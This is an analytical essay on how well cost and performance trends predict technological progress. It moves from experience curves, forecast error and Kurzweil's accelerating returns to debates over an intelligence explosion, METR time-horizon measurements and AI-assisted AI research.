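Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, tested six formulas for predicting the inflation-adjusted cost of 62 technologies, including chemicals, computer hardware, energy and beer, using records 10 to 39 years long. For each starting date, they fitted the formulas to the earlier data, predicted the later costs, and measured the difference between the logarithms of the predicted and actual costs.

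| Formula | What the cost of one unit depends on | How well it forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Wright | total number made so far | best overall |
| Wright, with a one-year delay | total number made up to the year before | about as well as Wright |
| Moore | time alone | nearly as well, slightly worse over long periods |
| Goddard | number made that year | worse over short periods |
| Sinclair, Klepper and Cohen | total so far and number made that year | worse over long periods |
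| Nordhaus | time and total so far | large, inconsistent errors |

Nordhaus's formula fitted past data well but forecast so poorly that the researchers left it out of the final comparison. A formula with more adjustable terms can fit chance variations in the data that won't recur.

Wright's and Moore's formulas performed similarly because production usually grew exponentially too. If cost falls as e^(−mt) while total production grows as e^(gt), then:

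cost is proportional to (total production)^(−m/g)

For example, if cost falls exponentially at a rate m of 0.1 and total production grows exponentially at a rate g of 0.3, each doubling of total production cuts the cost by about 21 percent. A forecast based on time is then the same as one based on production. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) reports that when one formula is wrong, the other is usually wrong in the same direction and by a similar amount.

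Wright's formula and Moore's give different forecasts once production stops growing. An industry that has made the same number of units every year for 50 years needs another 50 years to double its total output, and 100 more to double it again. Its yearly gains shrink under Wright's formula but continue unchanged under Moore's. The difference therefore matters more for a mature product such as the car than for a new one whose output is still growing fast.

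Even the better formulas give imprecise forecasts after a decade or two. Nagy and colleagues used Moore's formula, with data up to 2009, to forecast the cost of electricity from home solar panels. They expected 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with a typical error range of 3 to 12 cents, and 2 cents in 2030, with a range of 0.4 to 11 cents. The top of the range hardly fell between the two dates.

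### How fast does the error grow?

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out how wide such a range should be. They treat the logarithm of a technology's cost as a random walk with drift:

this year's value = last year's value + drift + shock

The drift is the average yearly change, and the shock is random. The standard deviation of the shocks, K, is the technology's volatility. In this model, costs don't return to an old trend line after an unusual year, so every shock permanently changes the starting point for later years.

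If m is the number of yearly changes in the record, the typical error of a forecast t years ahead is:

K × √(t + t²/m)

The t under the root comes from shocks that haven't happened yet, and the t²/m comes from not knowing the drift exactly. The second term is larger when the forecast covers more years than the record. For a 20-year forecast, the root is 10 with a record of 5 yearly changes, 6.3 with 20, and 5.3 with 49. A longer record can't reduce it below about 4.5, because future shocks remain unpredictable.

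Farmer and Lafond tested the formula on 53 technologies. They made 6,391 forecasts for up to 20 years ahead, each from only six years of data. They divided each error by the technology's recent volatility so that they could compare errors for milk and transistors directly.

The errors grew with time as the formula predicts, but the average squared error was about twice as large as predicted. One likely reason is that shocks persist, so an unusually good year tends to be followed by another. When Farmer and Lafond adjusted the formula for this, it matched the data well, although they had chosen the size of the adjustment to fit the same errors. In forecasts more than 11 years ahead, they also found signs that progress was slightly slower than predicted.

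Their test probably makes extrapolation look somewhat safer than it is. They began with 66 technologies and dropped 13, including nuclear power and gasoline, because their costs had not clearly fallen. They judged this from each technology's full record, including years that a forecaster at the time couldn't have seen, so they could have dropped a technology that improved for a while and then got worse.

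### A 20-year forecast for cars and chips

We can apply the adjusted formula to two series with 49 yearly changes each. The car-like series grows by 1.5 percent a year, like American fuel economy since 1975, with an assumed volatility of 0.03. This is plausible because the 21 percent jump from 1979 to 1980 would alone produce a volatility of about 0.025. The chip-like series doubles every two years, with an assumed volatility of 0.24, Farmer and Lafond's figure for transistor cost.

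Adjusting for persistent shocks raises the root for a 20-year forecast from 5.3 to 7.2. The typical error in the logarithm is then 0.22 (0.03 × 7.2) for the car-like series and 1.73 for the chip-like one.

| | Car-like series | Chip-like series |
|---|---|---|
| Middle forecast after 20 years | 1.35 times today's value | 1,000 times |
| 95 percent range | 0.88 to 2.1 times | 34 to 31,000 times |
| Chance of no improvement | about 8% | less than 0.01% |

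For fuel economy, the middle forecast for 2044 is about 37 miles per gallon, with a range of 24 to 56. The bottom of the range would be a fall of 12 percent, the same as between 1987 and 2004.

A forecaster can be far more confident that chips will improve than that cars will, but the size of the improvement is much harder to predict for chips. The top of the range for chips is about 900 times the bottom, compared with 2.3 times for cars. Farmer and Lafond found that technologies that improve quickly are generally more volatile, so a wide range is normal for them.

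The result for cars depends heavily on the assumed volatility. In Farmer and Lafond's data, the cost of American cars fell by about 8 percent a year over 21 years, with a volatility of 0.05. With that volatility, the chance that fuel economy doesn't improve in 20 years rises from 8 to about 20 percent. The calculation also assumes that fuel economy and transistor counts behave like the costs Farmer and Lafond designed the formula for, and it doesn't account for physical limits.

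### Trends that speed up

A constant average rate of improvement is a reasonable assumption for a few decades, but it fails for computing over a century or more. *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2011) examined six measures of storage, communication and computing speed, and found that all six grew faster than exponentially. Five of the records go back to the 19th century, and the technologies include punch cards and mechanical calculators.

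They couldn't establish which faster curve was right. On one candidate, the doubling time shrinks by the same amount every year until it reaches zero. Performance would then be infinite, which is impossible, so growth must slow down before that point. Another candidate is two ordinary exponentials, a slower one followed by a faster one. It scored slightly better on five of the six measures, but the differences were too small to decide between them. The curves lie close together over the recorded years and separate widely soon afterwards, much like the curves for corn.

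Such long trends may consist of many S-curves. *The real cost of sequencing* describes the long exponential trends in computing this way, with new innovations adding to the total as the contribution of older ones levels off. If so, anyone who extends such a trend for decades is relying on innovations that may not have been invented yet.

Progress may also accelerate because newer technologies improve faster than older ones, even if each improves at a steady rate. In *The Rate of Technological Improvement before and after the 1830s*, Lienhard (1979) compared 14 examples by how much they improved in 30 years, roughly an engineer's working life. The table shows six of them, with yearly rates calculated from his figures.

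| Technology | Measure | Years | Improvement in 30 years | Yearly rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanical clocks | accuracy | 1400–1920 | 1.95 times | 2.3% |
| Steam power plants | efficiency | 1742–1850 | 2.5 times | 3.1% |
| Land vehicles | top speed | 1803–1965 | 1.86 times | 2.1% |
| Aircraft | top speed | 1884–1967 | 10.1 times | 8.0% |
| Liquid-fuelled rockets | greatest height | 1926–1957 | 807 times | 25% |
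| Computers | calculating speed | 1945–1970 | 10¹² times | 151% |

Lienhard found that a technology's rate of improvement didn't change once the technology was established. Technologies begun before about 1832 all improved at similar rates, but later ones improved faster the later they began. He thought advances in technology had begun to speed up further advances, as industry set up research laboratories and trained professional engineers.

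Part of this acceleration may come from the different periods the records cover. The clock record covers five centuries, while the one for printed circuits covers 17 years. Short records of young technologies may show only the steep part of an S-curve, which would make these technologies seem to improve faster than old ones.

Lienhard's extrapolation shows the danger of extending a trend in rates of improvement. He calculated that if the pattern continued, a device invented in 1979 would improve 5 million-fold every decade. By the same equation, a device invented in 2026 would improve about 10²⁴-fold every decade, and no known technology has come close to that.

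His rule that each technology improves at a fixed rate has also failed for the fastest cars. He listed a land speed record of 614 miles per hour for 1965. At his rate, the record would have been about 1,190 by 1997, but the record set that year was 763. Aircraft speed had stalled as well.

A physical limit can slow a technology's progress long before it stops it, as happened with steam power. If efficiency had kept rising at its 1742 to 1850 rate, steam plants would have turned more than 100 percent of their fuel's energy into work by about 1910. Lienhard called the technology "complete" after about 1850, meaning that physics and materials limited it more than ingenuity did. But in his data the efficiency of the best plants rose from 14 percent in 1843 to 27 percent in 1902.

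### How much depends on effort?

Bloom and colleagues divide growth into two factors:

growth rate = research productivity × number of researchers

"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" estimates the number of researchers by dividing research spending by the wage of skilled workers. For Moore's law, it uses a steady growth rate of 35 percent a year from 1971 to 2014, compounded continuously, which equals 41 percent compounded annually. The estimated number of researchers rose 18-fold over the same period. Research productivity, which is the growth rate divided by the number of researchers, therefore fell to an eighteenth of its 1971 level, halving about every ten years.

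The multiple depends on whose research they count. It is 8 in their narrowest count of the whole industry and 26 in their broadest. For Intel alone it is 347, mostly because Intel was so small in 1971, when it did 0.4 percent of the industry's research.

If research productivity were constant, a constant number of researchers could keep an exponential trend going. But Bloom and colleagues suggest that it falls because each advance makes the next one harder to find. Suppose research productivity keeps falling as chips get denser, in the same proportion as since 1971, and the number of researchers stops growing. The growth rate after t years is then:

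0.35 / (1 + 0.068 × t)

Growth would fall to half its original rate after about 15 years. Over 20 years, chips would improve roughly 80-fold instead of 1,000-fold. They would keep improving, but by a smaller percentage each year, as corn did when research effort was constant.

Clancy cites Guzey and Rischel, who argue that studies of single technologies miss the main source of progress, because people progress mainly by creating new kinds of technology, as when they invented cars instead of breeding faster horses. Bloom and colleagues answer with figures for the whole American economy, which include the effects of new inventions. Research effort has risen 23-fold since the 1930s, yet productivity growth is no faster. This is strong evidence that more research hasn't brought faster growth, although Clancy points out that economy-wide productivity also changes for reasons unrelated to technology,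 such as a shift in spending towards services.

An industry can't increase its research faster than its income forever. Repeating the growth of 1971 to 2014 would require another 18-fold increase in chip research. *The real cost of sequencing* mentions Rock's law, the prediction that the cost of building a chip factory doubles about every four years. Such spending can continue only while the market for chips grows enough to pay for it.

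### A practical test

Before extending a trend, a forecaster can check whether the measure is stable, the record is long, the known limits are far away and the effort is likely to continue. The table applies these checks to two of the longest records.

| Check | American fuel economy | Transistors per chip |
|---|---|---|
| Stable measure | Mostly, but the EPA has changed its method and now counts electric cars | The count is stable, but says less about speed than it did before the mid-2000s |
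| Long record | 49 years, with large changes of direction | More than 50 years, with fairly steady growth |
| Known limits | About 55 mpg for an average-sized gasoline car at 65 mph, even with a 40 percent efficient engine | The size of atoms, though chips can also grow larger or add layers |
| Continuing effort | Depends on fuel prices, regulation and what buyers want | Depends on research budgets that keep growing |

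At an improvement rate of 1.5 percent a year, average fuel economy would reach 55 miles per gallon, the limit for gasoline cars, in about 2071. A forecast for 2036 is therefore well below that limit, but a forecast for 2080 can be right only if most buyers have switched to electric cars or to much smaller gasoline cars.

The weakest assumption in extending the fuel-economy trend is that carmakers will keep working to improve it. In 2025, Congress cut the fines for missing the fuel-economy standards to zero and ended the federal tax credit for buying an electric car. Average fuel economy fell the last time carmakers were under little pressure to save fuel.

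## Do these trends support a forecast of superhuman machine intelligence?

Few people have extended the trend in computing as far as Ray Kurzweil, whose book the forum readers of 2011 were arguing about. Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, claimed that technology improves at an accelerating rate because people use each generation of tools to build the next. He thought the rate of progress was doubling every ten years. On that assumption, the 21st century would bring this many years' worth of progress at the pace of 2000:

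(10 / ln 2) × (2^10 − 1) ≈ 14,800

Kurzweil's own figure was about 20,000 because he also expected the doubling time to shrink. He called the outcome the Singularity, a period when machines would be far more intelligent than people and change would be so rapid that it would rupture human history.

Kurzweil wrote that his law of accelerating returns "applies to all of technology", though he thought information technologies allowed the most precise measurements. He accepted that any single method follows an S-curve, but argued that a new method takes over when the old one nears its limit. He counted five methods in computing: electromechanical machines, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. Across these methods, computing speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years until 1966, and every year by 2001.

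His mathematical model has two parts. Computing power is proportional to knowledge of how to build computers, and computers add to that knowledge in proportion to their power. If W is knowledge, then:

yearly gain in W = c × W

This is ordinary exponential growth. To get acceleration, Kurzweil added spending on computers, N, which also grows exponentially:

yearly gain in W = c × N × W

The percentage gain is now c × N, so it rises only if spending rises. The model also leaves out the fall in research productivity that Bloom and colleagues found for chips.

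### Testing the law on cars and computers

Cars contradict the broad version of the law. If the rate of progress doubled every decade, a measure of cars that improved by 1 percent a year in 1975 would have improved by about 30 percent a year in 2024. None of the long records shows a rate near that, and growth in horsepower slowed. New methods don't always replace old ones either. Jets replaced ocean liners on long routes, but nothing faster has replaced the subsonic jet.

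Kurzweil has since narrowed the claim. *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024) applies the law to "information technologies like computing", which get cheaper because each advance makes the next easier to design. Slow progress in cars is not evidence against this narrower claim.

The narrower version fits better, but computing has not accelerated as he expected. He fitted this formula to 20th-century machines:

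log₁₀(calculations per second for $1,000) = 6 × 3.4^((year − 1900) / 100) − 11

It implies a gain of about 220,000-fold between 2005 and 2023. According to his 2024 book, the actual gain was about 11,200-fold, or one doubling every sixteen months. That is very fast exponential improvement, but slower than the yearly doubling he reported in 2001.

### Nordmann and his grandmother

In *Singular Simplicity* (2008), the philosopher Alfred Nordmann denied that progress was accelerating. He compared his own life with that of his grandmother, who was born in the 1880s and died in the 1960s. She saw the arrival of electric light, telephones, cars, aircraft, antibiotics and computers, and child mortality in industrialised countries fell by 80 percent in her lifetime. Nordmann, born in 1956, had mainly seen the spread of information technology and new methods of birth control.

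This is Cowen's argument about cars applied to technology in general, and it has the same weakness as counting features. One reader answered with a long list of later changes, including pacemakers, brain scans, satellite navigation and mobile phones. Nordmann's one statistic doesn't show a slowdown either. An 80 percent fall over 80 years is 2 percent a year. American infant mortality, a similar measure, fell from 26 deaths per 1,000 births in 1960 to 5.6 in 2022, or about 2.4 percent a year. The later fall was smaller in deaths per 1,000 births but slightly faster in percentage terms.

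Nordmann also argued that even a real trend needn't continue. His example was brain-machine interfaces, which let people send 2 bits a minute to a computer in 2002 and 40 bits, about five letters, in 2006. Enthusiasts expected the technology to reach the speed of speech by 2020. Nordmann dismissed the forecast because sending the bits took so much concentration. In 2023, a team at Stanford reported that a paralysed woman with electrodes in her brain could communicate at 62 words a minute, compared with about 160 in normal conversation. The enthusiasts were too optimistic, but progress was much faster than Nordmann's objection would suggest.

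J. Storrs Hall, who writes about nanotechnology, replied to Nordmann in Foresight Institute's *What Singularity?* He agreed that middle-class life was about as comfortable in the 1950s as it is now. But he blamed this lack of progress on opposition to visible technologies such as nuclear power, and thought science had kept advancing out of public view. He wrote that if the opposition faded, the stored-up knowledge could produce huge advances almost overnight.

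Hall's explanation may be partly right for nuclear power, but it doesn't work for cars. Nobody campaigned against better mileage, and governments often demanded it. Friction, air resistance and buyers' preferences better explain the slow progress. Two of his examples of recent science are also doubtful. Physicists had a workable quantum theory of electromagnetism by about 1950, before Nordmann was born, and nobody has yet mapped all the connections in a human brain.

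Smil's objection is narrower than Nordmann's. He argued in IEEE Spectrum that rapid progress in chips had raised false hopes for other technologies, including self-driving electric cars, hypersonic aircraft and printed human hearts. Driverless electric taxis now carry passengers, while the other two remain experimental. The rates of improvement he reports for steel, turbines and lighting are a good reason not to expect physical machines to improve as fast as chips. But a forecast about AI depends much more on chips than on steel, and Smil never claimed that chips would improve slowly.

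### The slowdown that didn't come

In about 2014, the writer whose forum essay started the argument over Dally's remark described a scenario in which computing slowed to one doubling every 10 to 25 years, which he considered the norm for industry. In that scenario, revolutionary products would appear only about once a generation.

That norm means growth of 2.8 to 7.2 percent a year, which is faster than either average fuel economy or engine power has grown since 1975. Only deaths per mile, which halve about every 25 years, have improved fast enough to reach the slow end of the range. The norm fits the best batteries, electric motors and engines in the MIT data better than it fits whole cars.

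Progress in computing did not slow that much. If the doubling time had been ten years from 2014, computing power per dollar would have less than doubled by 2023. Nearly all of Kurzweil's 11,200-fold gain would have had to come between 2005 and 2014, with a doubling every nine months. That is far faster than Intel's processors were improving by the end of that period. Progress in ordinary processors did slow, but AI developers moved their work to graphics processors, which do many calculations at once. To that extent, Kurzweil was right that new methods would take over.

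### Does intelligence grow with computing power?

Cheaper computing supports a forecast of superhuman intelligence only if it makes machines more intelligent. Kurzweil estimated in 2001 that the brain performs 2 × 10^16 calculations per second, from 100 billion neurons with 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second per connection. The fastest supercomputer exceeded that speed in 2013 and was not intelligent in any ordinary sense. Kurzweil had warned that hardware would not be enough, and expected scientists to learn the software by copying the brain.

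The computer scientist Ed Felten questioned the link between computing power and intelligence in a series of blog posts in early 2018. In the first, Princeton CITP's *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity*, he wrote that virtually nothing in nature or human society grows faster than exponentially for long. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, replied in the comments that human population and output had done so for most of history. The population growth rate rose from 0.001 percent a year to 0.01, then 0.1, then 1 percent. Christiano's argument was the stronger one, and the long computing records that Nagy and colleagues studied are further counterexamples to Felten's claim.

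Felten's next post for Princeton CITP made a stronger argument, based on chess. Chess players have Elo ratings, and a player rated 100 points above an opponent should score 64 percent against that opponent. The best programs' ratings had risen in a nearly straight line for more than 30 years, even though computing power and the quality of the algorithms had both grown exponentially. Felten reasoned that if designing better machines is like chess, a machine that improves itself will not set off an intelligence explosion.

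The next table compares this possibility with two others. In each column, intelligence starts at 100 and at first rises by 10 points a year. After that, the yearly gain depends on how intelligent the machine has become.

| Year | Gain proportional to the logarithm of intelligence | Gain proportional to intelligence | Gain proportional to intelligence squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
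| 5 | 152 | 165 | 200 |
| 9 | 197 | 246 | 1,000 |
| 10 | 208 | 272 | infinite |
| 20 | 330 | 739 | – |
| 40 | 596 | 5,460 | – |

The first column, Felten's case, grows only slightly faster than a straight line. The second grows exponentially. The third grows like an intelligence explosion, the idea that machines that design better machines would soon far surpass people. All three include self-improvement, so showing that AI helps build better AI is not enough to predict an explosion.

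### Points or odds?

Some readers objected that the straight line in chess came from the choice of scale. In Princeton CITP's *Singularity Skepticism 3* (2018), Felten agreed that any linear measure can become exponential, and the reverse, by rescaling. Chess programs had gained about 50 Elo points a year. Expressed as the odds of winning against a fixed opponent, that is:

10^(50/400) ≈ 1.33

The odds therefore grew by 33 percent a year and doubled every 2.4 years, close to the pace of Moore's law. Felten preferred Elo points because chess officials had chosen them long before the debate about AI, and because the US Chess Federation divides players into classes 200 points wide. Another reader thought that ratings only rank players, so no growth rate calculated from them meant anything. Felten conceded that this might be true of chess. In Princeton CITP's *Singularity Skepticism 4*, he turned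 to tasks such as image recognition, where an error rate is a more natural measure.

Felten also expected chess programs to level off. The best ones in early 2018 had ratings of about 3,400 to 3,500, and one estimate put perfect play at about 3,600, which they would reach in a few years at their usual pace. But the best human players have never reached 2,900. Chess programs became superhuman while improving at a steady rate, and a limit on further progress came only after they had passed the best humans. Superhuman intelligence, as opposed to an intelligence explosion, doesn't require exponential growth on any particular scale.

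### Thorstad's case against an explosion

The philosopher David Thorstad makes a more systematic case in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), which gives five reasons to doubt that self-improving machines will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He argues that such a large claim needs unusually strong evidence, that ideas get harder to find, that a single bottleneck can hold up the whole process, and that resources and physical laws set limits. He also argues that intelligence seems to grow more slowly than computing power.

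Thorstad cites a study by Thompson and colleagues of chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil exploration. In all five, users applied exponentially more computing power and got roughly linear improvements. Thorstad also notes that the best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022. That is 25 doublings in 50 years, but few people would say that computers had become 33 million times more intelligent.

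Some people expect artificial researchers to escape the problem that new ideas get harder to find. Thorstad replies that the difficulty lies in the problems themselves, so artificial researchers would face it too, just as a new angler would struggle in a pond where the easy fish have already been caught. The philosopher David Chalmers argued that small differences in ability can produce large differences in results. His example was Alan Turing, who helped to invent the computer, whereas an average person would have designed nothing important. Thorstad answers that this is one observation from the start of computing, when easy discoveries were plentiful. Many of Turing's contemporaries may also have been more intelligent than he was without being able to design such machines.

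Population growth shows why he distrusts extrapolation. A well-known 1960 model, fitted to the accelerating growth of world population, predicted that the population would become infinite in 2026. The actual population in 2026 is about 8.3 billion.

These arguments count heavily against a forecast that intelligence will multiply a thousandfold in a few years, but much less against one that AI will overtake the best humans. Thorstad grants for the sake of argument that AI may approach human intelligence, and he accepts that harder ideas may not stop research that goes only a little beyond current knowledge. He also challenged his opponents to supply a plausible measure of intelligence that had grown exponentially and wrote that nobody had done so, but researchers proposed one a year later.

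### What AI's own records show

The measure came from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. METR records how long human experts take to do a set of tasks, mostly in software. It then fits a curve to each AI system's results to find the length of task at which the system succeeds half the time, as METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains. This length is called the system's time horizon.

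Time horizons have doubled every few months, but the rate depends on the tasks. When METR (2026) changed its tasks and testing software in January, its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35 and 57 percent, while those for the newer GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 rose by 55 and 11 percent. That made the measured trend steeper, although the AI systems were the same. Another benchmark, WeirdML, gives a similar doubling time but time horizons almost four times as long.

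By the summer of 2026, METR's tasks were too easy to measure the best systems well, and METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. In November it published results from a larger set that included much longer tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) concluded that these capabilities were also getting harder to measure. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) says that systems such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, based on a report by The Information. The time horizon doubles every 3.6 months, a tenfold increase each year.

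The same tests found clear weaknesses. According to an MIT Technology Review account summarised in Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked AI systems to design new evaluations, and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful. The systems also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers can train a system by trial and error on code or mathematics, where a computer can check the answer, but this is much harder when success depends on judgement or takes months to confirm.

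The research organisation Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one index. Its *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports a score of 142.3 for OpenAI's o1 in December 2024, and its *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports 167 for Astra in September 2026. That is a gain of about 14 points a year. The pace has been fairly steady since 2024 and was slower before then.

METR's exponential trend and Epoch's linear one are compatible. Epoch's scale works much like Elo, in that a gap in points translates into odds of success. If the time horizon doubles every 3.6 months while the index rises by 14 points a year, each doubling corresponds to about 4 points. Whether progress looks exponential or linear depends on whether a two-week task counts as twice as hard as a one-week task or only one step harder.

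Both measures may overstate what AI does in ordinary work. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares the forecasts with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. He found that the tasks AI could complete there were far shorter than the METR trend suggests. In OpenAI's research, the length of task that AI completed 80 percent of the time grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations had predicted. Benchmarks favour clear-cut tasks with answers a computer can check, while real work is messier. Four months is a short period for measuring a trend, but METR's results on judgement support the same conclusion.

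### What could make AI slow down as cars did?

Money is one possible limit. Cottier and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the cost of training the largest AI models had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016. At that rate, a training cost of $100 million would grow to about $8 billion after five years and more than $600 billion after ten. Developers can't sustain that growth for long unless their income grows as fast.

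If spending on training stopped growing, progress would depend more on cheaper hardware and better algorithms. With computing power per dollar doubling every sixteen months, a 2.4-fold yearly rise in spending doubles the total computing power used for training about every six months. With flat spending, the doubling time would be sixteen months, which is much slower but still far shorter than the decades that cars take.

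Energy and construction could also slow AI progress. Thorstad notes that better hardware requires mines, factories and power supplies, which nobody can make thousands of times more efficient overnight. Smil measured slow improvement in these industries. An AI company can buy chips that improve quickly, but it may have to wait years for the power lines and generators to run them.

Reliability has limited driverless cars, and it may limit other AI systems too. Suppose a system has the same chance of making a fatal mistake in every hour of a task, and finishes a 40-hour task half the time. Its chance of finishing a task of t hours is then:

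2^(−t / 40)

The system would succeed 80 percent of the time on tasks of about 13 hours, but 99 percent of the time only on tasks of about 35 minutes. For a company that needs 99 percent reliability, it would be much less capable than METR's headline figure suggests. If time horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, though, its successors would reach 99 percent reliability on 40-hour tasks about 22 months later. In this simple model, requiring higher reliability delays the use of AI but doesn't change how fast it improves.

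Some of the limits on cars don't apply to AI. A car must carry people, and buyers keep it for a dozen years or more. An AI company can improve a system for all its users in a day, and Kurzweil pointed out that one machine can copy what another has learned, whereas every person has to learn French separately.

### AI that does AI research

Unlike a better car, a better AI system can help researchers build its successor. METR looked for evidence of this at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, between August and October 2026. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its systems on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times.

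METR ruled out faster growth in computing power as the cause and attributed about 80 percent of the acceleration to the use of AI. If the effects of AI and other causes are additive, AI raised the pace from about 1.2 to 2 times the old rate. Researchers mostly used Claude as an assistant, and few of its contributions were fully autonomous.

Anthropic's employees gave much higher figures in informal polls, and some said that the latest system let them work up to 12 times as fast. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence. But even if they were right, the company as a whole could have sped up far less. If AI makes half of the work 12 times as fast and leaves the other half unchanged, the overall speed is:

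1 / (0.5 + 0.5 / 12) ≈ 1.8 times the original

This is Thorstad's bottleneck in numbers. Even infinitely fast AI would only double the speed until it could also help with the other half.

The estimate of a twofold acceleration is uncertain because the index again measures tasks that are easy to check, and because progress in the comparison period may have been unusually slow. Anthropic also removed from the published version most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, saying it could help competitors, so readers have to rely on METR's judgement. Most of the evidence for acceleration comes from unreleased systems, which may be why Epoch's index of public systems shows a steady pace.

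Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read AI newsletter, drew a much stronger conclusion in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. He wrote that a naive extrapolation put full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their successors with little human help, less than a year away. He noted that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up research by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. METR saw no major shortage of algorithms, computing power or data that would stop progress in the next 12 months, but it had little confidence in that conclusion and had changed its mind about such obstacles several times.

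An intelligence explosion requires each improvement to raise the pace of progress again, so a single doubling of the pace is not enough. If Anthropic's systems now gain twice as many points a year and continue at that rate, their scores will follow a steeper straight line. Anthropic had earlier reported an acceleration of 1.7 times, but METR's figure was higher because it included newer, unreleased systems, so the two figures don't show that the pace rose between the reports. AI systems can add to the research effort, but progress accelerates only if they do so faster than new ideas become harder to find.

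### How far apart are the forecasts?

Kurzweil has predicted since 1999 that a machine will pass as human in a demanding conversation test by 2029, and since 2005 that the Singularity will come around 2045. Thorstad cites two older surveys of AI researchers, published in 2016 by Müller and Bostrom and by Grace and colleagues. Grace and others repeated the survey in 2023 with 2,778 researchers. The table compares these forecasts with an extension of METR's latest trend.

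| Source | Event | Date |
|---|---|---|
| METR's trend, extended | AI finishes half of checkable tasks that take a person a working year | mid-2028 |
| Kurzweil | machine passes a demanding conversation test | 2029 |
| Kurzweil | Singularity | about 2045 |
| Survey, 2023 | 50% chance that machines outperform people at every task | 2047 |
| Müller and Bostrom | 50% chance of human-level AI | 2050 |
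| Grace and colleagues, 2016 | 50% chance of human-level AI | about 2056 |

The first date assumes a time horizon of 40 hours in November 2026 and a working year of 2,000 hours. The time horizon must then grow 50-fold, or between five and six doublings. That would take about 20 months if it doubles every 3.6 months, but until early 2030 if it doubles every seven months. Even an exact forecast of this measure would not be a forecast of superhuman intelligence, because the measure leaves out judgement, reliability and all the work that a computer can't check.

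The experts' answers also depend on how the question is worded. In the 2023 survey, the researchers gave a 50 percent chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. When asked about automating every occupation, they gave the same chance by 2116, although a machine that can do every task should be able to do every job. The International AI Safety Report of 2026, a review by more than 100 experts, gave no single date. Its contributors considered a slowdown, steady progress and a sharp acceleration all plausible before 2030.
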